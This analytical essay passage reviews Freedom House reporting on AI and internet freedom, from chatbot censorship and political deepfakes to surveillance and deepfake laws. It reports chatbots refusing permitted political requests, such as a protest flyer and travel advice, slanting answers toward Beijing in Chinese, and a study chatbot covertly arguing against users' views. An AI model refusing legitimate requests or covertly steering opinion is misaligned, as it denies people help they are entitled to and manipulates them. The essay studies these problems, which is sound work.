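Researchers couldn't retrain closed American models, so they compared the models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. Evaluators rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* also reports signs of censorship in every model tested, using a classifier that recognises sanitised Chinese text with 91 percent accuracy.

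The hopeful side of the double-edged argument is therefore only partly right. A person in China who reaches an American chatbot will usually get an answer about a forbidden subject, and the answer will usually include the main facts. But it's likely to be more favorable to the government than the answer an English speaker gets.

American models also refuse some political requests without any order from Beijing. According to Osmonbekov, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, ran tests in Australia on ten models from American companies and DeepSeek. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent for five freer countries. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, in one case because such criticism could be "sensitive or illegal"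 in China. A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence of government control. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so developers can avoid such refusals.

### Running Chinese models abroad

Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The copy does not include filters that run on the original service's servers. When a user asks Ernie Bot a sensitive question, for example, Baidu's servers sometimes suggest a new topic and erase the conversation.

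A local copy of a model keeps whatever the model learned in training, including any habit of refusing, and has the same gaps in its knowledge. Pan and Xu tested the models through their developers' programming interfaces, where filters may also operate, so their figures don't show how many of DeepSeek's refusals would remain in a local copy. Further training could remove some of them. If 6,400 examples can push Llama 2 towards Beijing's views, a similar number might push a Chinese model the other way, though this would not necessarily restore every missing fact.

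The bigger difficulty may be noticing the problem. A company testing a travel assistant would probably not think to check for political censorship, yet DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu advice on visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suspect it refused because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. They also say that GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Alibaba's Qwen model, has raised similar concerns.

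### Vietnam, Russia and "sovereign AI"

Vietnam's first response to ChatGPT was milder than China's. Officials warned people not to use it, claiming that it "distorts", smears and opposes the state and the Communist Party. Freedom House mentions no Vietnamese order like the one China gave Tencent and Ant. By 2025, however, it reported that Vietnam's AI rules, like China's, required chatbots to follow the party line on sensitive topics.

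Freedom House gave weaker evidence about Russia than about China. Its 2023 blog post said the Russian authorities had moved to make chatbots reinforce censorship, but the essay reports only that Yandex, Sistemma and other Russian companies had launched chatbots, which companies also do in countries without censorship.

Later tests make the suspicion more plausible. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures in several languages. YandexGPT and GigaChat, the chatbot of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, refused very often in Russian. The other models showed no clear tendency to refuse most often in their home language, but Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. The Russian pattern would make sense if the companies mainly wanted to avoid trouble with a domestic audience, but the study can't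 show whether officials asked for it. It also counted some replies as refusals when they only stated that the model had no information about the person.

*Freedom on the Net* did not follow up its chatbot findings with new tests. The next edition, *The Struggle for Trust Online* (Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker, 2024), focused on elections, and its key findings mention generative AI in connection with campaign rules. The 2025 edition returned to the subject under the heading "AI sovereignty", the idea that a government should keep significant control over the AI systems, data and computing infrastructure its country uses.

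Freedom House sees good reasons for countries to develop their own AI, such as protecting sensitive data and building models that work in local languages, but it worries that authoritarian governments will build censorship into these models. In June 2025 Russia and Belarus announced a plan for AI based on "fundamental and traditional values", language both governments also use to justify restricting the internet. Iran announced a national AI platform that a senior scientist on the project said could work even if the country cut itself off from the global internet. In Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, the government's science agency released Pathumma, a model meant to understand "Thai context and culture".

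Iran is the most worrying of these cases, because a chatbot that works offline could make it easier for the government to sustain an internet shutdown. For Thailand, Freedom House identifies a risk but gives no example of Pathumma refusing a question or flattering the king. It could easily have checked by asking Pathumma and a foreign model the same few dozen questions in Thai.

In an essay for the 2026 edition, Vesteinsson gives the subject one sentence, noting concern that AI models can reinforce the censorship practices of governments like Russia's and China's. The essay doesn't discuss the studies that had tested this by then, though they offer much better evidence than Freedom House had in 2023.

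### Impact assessments

In 2023, Freedom House asked companies to assess how entering a repressive market would affect human rights, and to publish the results. No major chatbot developer appears to have published such an assessment, and the 2026 essay names none that has. In 2025, Freedom House asked companies that supply AI infrastructure and cloud services to conduct human rights due diligence, particularly on projects that could restrict expression or expand surveillance, but the essay doesn't explicitly ask them to publish it.

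The request matters more in the Persian Gulf than in China, where the authorities keep ChatGPT out anyway. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a huge AI infrastructure project with the United States. US officials had already scrutinized G42, the country's leading AI company, over its apparent ties to surveillance and spyware firms. A useful assessment of the project would cover who may use the computing power and whether the American suppliers can cut off a customer who uses it to monitor dissidents.

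## Venezuela's AI news presenters, other fabricated media and AI surveillance

In early 2023, Venezuelan state media posted videos in which AI-generated news presenters gave a flattering account of the country's economy. The presenters' channel, House of News Español, was also fabricated. Freedom House calls it an international English-language channel, though the name suggests that its makers wanted it to pass for the Spanish service of one. They presumably invented a foreign broadcaster because viewers who distrust state television might believe the same claims from one.

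The videos came from a tool made by Synthesia, a company that combines machine learning with recordings of paid actors. A customer types a script and the software produces a video of an actor's likeness reading it, so a propagandist doesn't need a studio, camera crew or willing presenter.

Freedom House originally wrote that Synthesia itself had produced the videos, and a photo caption described the channel as "created by the company Synthesia". Freedom House corrected the web version on 21 November 2023, seven weeks after publication. Clients had used Synthesia's tool to make the broadcast, which the company said violated its terms of service. The downloadable PDF still has the old wording in both places.

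A company that sells a self-service tool may only have failed to check its customers or their scripts. That problem has different remedies from a company's decision to produce propaganda to order. Freedom House left the sentence introducing the case unchanged, so the corrected essay still describes AI companies as being "enlisted" for state-linked disinformation.

The essay doesn't identify the clients who ordered the videos. State media spread them, but a contractor or a party supporter could have placed the order. Freedom House also gives no viewing figures for the videos, though it gives a rough idea of the audience in a similar case. Graphika linked Synthesia to pro-Beijing clips from another invented station, Wolf News, which were of poor quality and reached few of the Americans they targeted.

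Freedom House's later editions mostly covered more direct methods of repression in Venezuela. Funk and colleagues report that the authorities blocked Signal, X and many news sites around the July 2024 presidential election, which the opposition's tallies showed Nicolás Maduro had lost. In February 2025 the opposition activist Nelson Piñero was sentenced to 15 years in prison for criticising the government on social media. Compared with these measures, the fake presenters seem a minor part of how Maduro's government controlled the internet.

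### Who is in the 16 countries

Venezuela is one of the 16 countries that Freedom House lists for AI-made political content. It is unusual among the cases in the 2023 edition because state media spread the material.

| Country | AI-made material | Who spread it |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | Presenters on an invented news channel | State media |
| Pakistan | Video of a woman facing riot police | Imran Khan, a former prime minister in conflict with the military |
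| Nigeria | Audio of an opposition candidate apparently planning to rig the 2023 election | Not identified |
| United States | Images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, who led the federal response to COVID-19 | Accounts tied to a rival Republican campaign |
| Brazil | A trusted news outlet appearing to report that President Jair Bolsonaro led the polls | Not identified |
| France | Police beating an elderly man during protests | Social media users, often with criticism of President Macron |

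The count of 16 therefore covers countries where such material appeared, whether or not their governments made it. Khan, for example, opposed the people in power, and the French image hurt the president. Readers who saw the figure under the title "The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence" could easily have assumed that it counted governments that made such material.

Freedom House also found progovernment commentators in at least 47 countries, double the number a decade earlier. The survey grew in that time, but it already covered 65 countries in 2014, so its growth can explain only a little of the increase. The key findings attribute the commentators to "47 governments", while the essay refers to 47 countries, which is more careful wording because parties and private supporters also pay for this work.

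Countries are counted among the 16 for the use of AI and among the 47 for whose interests the deception serves, so the 16 are not necessarily a subset of the 47. The two lists can overlap, as in Kyrgyzstan, where political parties hired bloggers and high school students to post propaganda. One group there reportedly paid $350,000 for an AI-generated network that created 150 fake profiles a day.

Freedom House says the number of countries might really have been low in 2023 because governments and their contractors need time to adopt a new technology and the early tools worked best in English. It still considers 16 an undercount because unlabelled fakes are hard to recognise. They are also hard to trace to their authors for the same reason, so two rows of the table have no name in the last column.

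### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Generative AI also makes it easier for politicians to dismiss authentic recordings as fake. In April 2023 someone leaked recordings in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, a prominent official in the ruling party of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, disparaged his colleagues. He said they were machine-generated, but independent researchers concluded that at least one was authentic.

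Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that software can imitate a voice, anyone caught on tape can claim the recording is fake. Making that claim takes seconds, while testing a recording takes experts, time and preferably the original file. Even a good test may leave some doubt, and in this case the finding of authenticity didn't cover every clip.

An Ethiopian case from the same month was harder to resolve. State-affiliated media released audio that supposedly linked a militia to the killing of a ruling party member. An organisation then reported that someone had manipulated the audio with AI, and a fact-checking group accused that organisation of being fake.

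The 16-country count isn't designed to capture false accusations of AI fakery, which require no AI-made content. A country could suffer a good deal from them and still be missing from the list.

### Did AI supercharge disinformation?

Freedom House warned in its 2023 key findings that generative AI "threatens to supercharge online disinformation campaigns", but in a graphic in the same PDF it wrote only that the technology was "slowly beginning to enhance" them. Which description has held up better depends on whether one measures how much fake material people produce, how many see it, or whether it changes their minds.

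The use of generative AI for false and misleading content has clearly grown. Funk and colleagues found that people used it this way "frequently" in the year to May 2024, though their report didn't repeat the country count. Before Rwanda's July 2024 election, for example, a network of accounts spread AI-generated messages and images supporting President Paul Kagame. In the 2025 edition, Freedom House described bots in Ghana that posted ChatGPT-written messages supporting the governing party. It also reported that government-linked influencers in India and Pakistan had posted waves of inflammatory AI-made content after a terrorist attack in Kashmir. Fake news sites now often use AI to produce enough articles to look like real news sites.

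However, the European Digital Media Observatory, an independent network that the EU set up, found generative AI in only about 4 percent of the false narratives it detected in June 2024, the month of the European Parliament elections. The share is probably higher now because the tools have become much cheaper and better.

There is also little sign that AI led many more governments to deploy progovernment commentators. Freedom House estimated in 2023 that 68 percent of the world's internet users lived in countries where the authorities did this. In 2025 the figure was 70 percent. Governments that already deployed commentators could still have been using them much more, which these figures don't measure.

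In the 2025 edition, the question on manipulation still had the largest long-term decline, but Freedom House attributes this mainly to older methods: paid commenters, automated accounts and pressure on online media.

Influence operations that use AI don't always reach a large audience. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted operations linked to China, Iran, Israel and Russia that used ChatGPT but attracted little engagement. In October 2026 it reported more mixed results, which The Record covered in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to draw little attention. Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in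 Latin America with apparently unwitting local staff. They were more successful, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

The Russian success seems to owe at least as much to the front organisation as to the chatbot. A forged document is more convincing when it comes from a research centre with real employees. Russian operatives could have forged documents without AI, though ChatGPT probably made the work faster. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting that it catches such operations early, and it can't see the ones that run on other companies' models.

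There is least evidence on whether AI-assisted disinformation changes people's opinions. Funk and colleagues concluded that such disinformation had a "minimal impact on electoral outcomes", but they also pointed to a major research gap in detecting these campaigns. The lack of known effects is weaker evidence that there were none when few people are in a position to find them.

In an experiment, researchers know who received the persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people using a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

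This suggests that secretly steering people through a chatbot has little effect, though a one-point shift could still matter in a very close election. The result for open argument is more worrying, because it suggests that a government might gain more from a popular chatbot that argues its case directly than from a thousand fake accounts. But the experiment covered only one policy and didn't test forged videos or bot posts, which work differently.

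On the evidence so far, "supercharge" is a fair description of AI's effect on the production of fabricated media, but it exaggerates the effect on reach. Nobody has shown such an effect on public opinion.

### AI surveillance

The 2023 essay opens by saying that surveillance systems "rapidly trawl social media for signs of dissent" and that governments use facial scans to identify and track prodemocracy protesters. Surveillance also appears under four of the six rights in a graphic on how AI can harm people. But Freedom House doesn't count the countries that use AI for surveillance, and it describes no case as fully as those of India and Venezuela. The essay's most concrete example of watching dissidents online is from Myanmar, where the army and its informants shared information about them in Telegram groups, which requires no AI.

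Freedom House's own summary of the edition names censorship and disinformation as "two ways that AI is undermining internet freedom". That is a more accurate description of the research. The one subquestion that mentions AI surveillance has no score of its own, so it provides no separate measure of AI surveillance.

The claims are plausible, and there was evidence for them at the time. In March 2023 Reuters reported, after reviewing more than 2,000 Russian court cases, that Moscow's facial recognition cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Court files are better evidence than a supplier's promises because they record what the police did. Facial recognition systems convert each face on camera into a set of numbers and compare it with stored photographs. If police add photographs of known activists, they can stop someone in a metro station on the way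 to a protest.

Iran's use of AI surveillance is less certain. In April 2023 its police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women who broke the compulsory dress code, then send them warnings by text message. Doing this automatically would require matching a face to an identity record and that record to a phone number. The announcement established what the police intended, but officers could also identify some women by hand or from car number plates. The police also had a reason to overstate what the cameras could do, because even an exaggerated claim might frighten women into complying.

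In its 2025 edition, Freedom House treated AI surveillance mainly as a risk, writing that investment in AI may make monitoring more effective, especially in the Gulf monarchies. The 2026 edition reports that US federal agencies extensively monitored online activists who opposed immigration enforcement in Minnesota, but it doesn't specify whether the agencies used AI.

Vesteinsson reports that by June 2026, 10 of the 38 countries in the survey had proposed, passed or introduced laws that make online services check users' ages. Some services do so by analysing a scan of the face. A Turkish bill would send every check on social media users through a government identity portal. This would tie accounts to real names, so the police would have little need for AI to find out who wrote a post.

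Freedom House recommended that companies exporting surveillance technology publish annual reports listing the countries they sell to. If companies had done this, Freedom House could have had better data. The lists wouldn't show how governments use the technology, but they would be a reasonable start for counting the countries that buy it.

### Labels, election rules and the EU's limits on surveillance

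Freedom House asked companies to label AI-made content with a cryptographic signature to help people recognise fakes. The software that creates a video attaches a signed record of its origin, and a platform can check that nobody has altered the record. This works well when users are honest, but someone who wants to deceive can film the screen or use a tool that adds no signature, so viewers can't tell from a missing label whether a video is real. Venezuelan state media could have removed a signature from the Synthesia videos before posting them.

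Some governments have adopted rules for labelling AI-made media. India did so in February 2026. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to mark such media in a machine-readable way and users to disclose deepfakes. The EU originally set August 2026 as the start date for these requirements, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply.

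Freedom House wanted the US Federal Election Commission to prohibit campaigns from intentionally misrepresenting candidates with AI-made or manipulated images. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule and said that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation also covers AI. That ban mainly concerns people who pretend to speak for a rival's campaign, so it would probably allow the images of Trump embracing Fauci.

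States moved faster, and at least 19 had passed laws on generative AI in elections by July 2024, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. Michigan, for instance, requires labels on AI-generated political advertisements and makes it a crime to deceive voters with unlabelled ones in the 90 days before an election. South Korea banned deepfakes from campaign material in the 90 days before an election, with up to seven years in prison for offenders. Taiwan took a milder approach and lets candidates ask platforms to remove a misleading deepfake of themselves once technical experts confirm that it is AI-made.

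Broad bans would also cover some uses that Freedom House seems to view sympathetically. In 2024 Imran Khan's party used an AI avatar to deliver speeches he had written in prison, and the Belarusian opposition created an AI candidate that could speak without risking arrest.

Freedom House also urged the Biden administration to complete an executive order on AI with safeguards against discrimination, limits on data use, and requirements for notice and explanation. President Biden signed an order on 30 October 2023, less than four weeks after the report came out. Among other things, it directed the Commerce Department to develop guidance on labelling AI-made content. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Freedom House had anticipated this risk when it asked Congress to write AI protections into law. It also asked Congress to write Biden's order on spyware into law, explicitly so that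 the rules would survive a change of president.

The EU did more, though less than Freedom House wanted. Freedom House called for the AI Act to prohibit AI in facial recognition, "predictive policing" and real-time biometric identification. Since February 2025 the act has banned the following:

- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
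- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes

The act would bar European police from copying Moscow's system to stop activists on their way to a peaceful protest, but it would let them, under certain conditions, run facial recognition on recordings afterwards to identify a suspect. It also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security, a label that some governments apply broadly to dissent.

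### The arrests in San Luis Potosí

In November 2025 the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí passed a law against deepfakes that shows how such laws can harm the press. It set a prison sentence of one to three years for using AI to simulate a real person's voice, image or identity without consent and for an improper purpose (Estrada, 2026, *Congreso de San Luis Potosí deroga la Ley Serrano*). According to Vesteinsson, it also criminalised intentionally spreading AI-made disinformation, with an exception for journalism.

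On 21 May 2026 state police arrested Eréndira Reyes, who runs the Facebook news page San Wicho Times and a magazine, and her daughter Alejandra Hermosillo, also a journalist. The Committee to Protect Journalists called for their immediate release in its alert *Journalists in Mexican state of San Luis Potosí jailed* (2026).

Accounts differ on why the women were arrested. Vesteinsson attributes the arrests to their reporting on a video in which a local gang accused the governor, Ricardo Gallardo, of corruption. Gallardo said the video was AI-generated. Juárez's *Senadora Ruth González desata cacería de periodistas en SLP* (2026) traces the case to a complaint by the governor's wife, a senator, about an AI-made image of her. Both may be right, since according to Entre Líneas' *Encarcela SLP a periodistas por hacer contenido en IA* (2026), the press freedom group Article 19 described two investigations,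 one over a video about the governor and one over a photo of the senator.

Article 19 also reported a third arrest that day, that of Christian Herrera, who runs a local crime page, and warrants for ten more people. Most of the people the authorities pursued had shared the material but not made it.

A judge initially ordered three months of pretrial detention for Reyes and Hermosillo. *Segob informa liberación de periodistas de San Luis Potosí* (Mercado, 2026) reported that they were free by early June. Their release didn't clear them, because the case was only suspended on the condition that they meet several requirements for a year, according to Pulso's *Quedan libres dos acusadas por uso indebido de IA*. By the end of July the state congress had repealed the law, though legislators were preparing a replacement.

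Gallardo's video may well have been fake, and Article 19's account treats it as AI-made. The law was dangerous either way, because it gave officials a much stronger version of the liar's dividend. Thiagarajan could only deny the Tamil Nadu tapes, while an official in San Luis Potosí could call a recording fake and see the people who reported on it jailed before anyone established whether it was.

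Freedom House's proposal for US elections was much narrower, covering only parties, political committees and candidates who intentionally misrepresent someone. Taiwan's requirement for technical confirmation would also have helped in San Luis Potosí, provided the experts were independent of the governor. An exception for journalism gives journalists little protection if prosecutors can ignore it until after an arrest.
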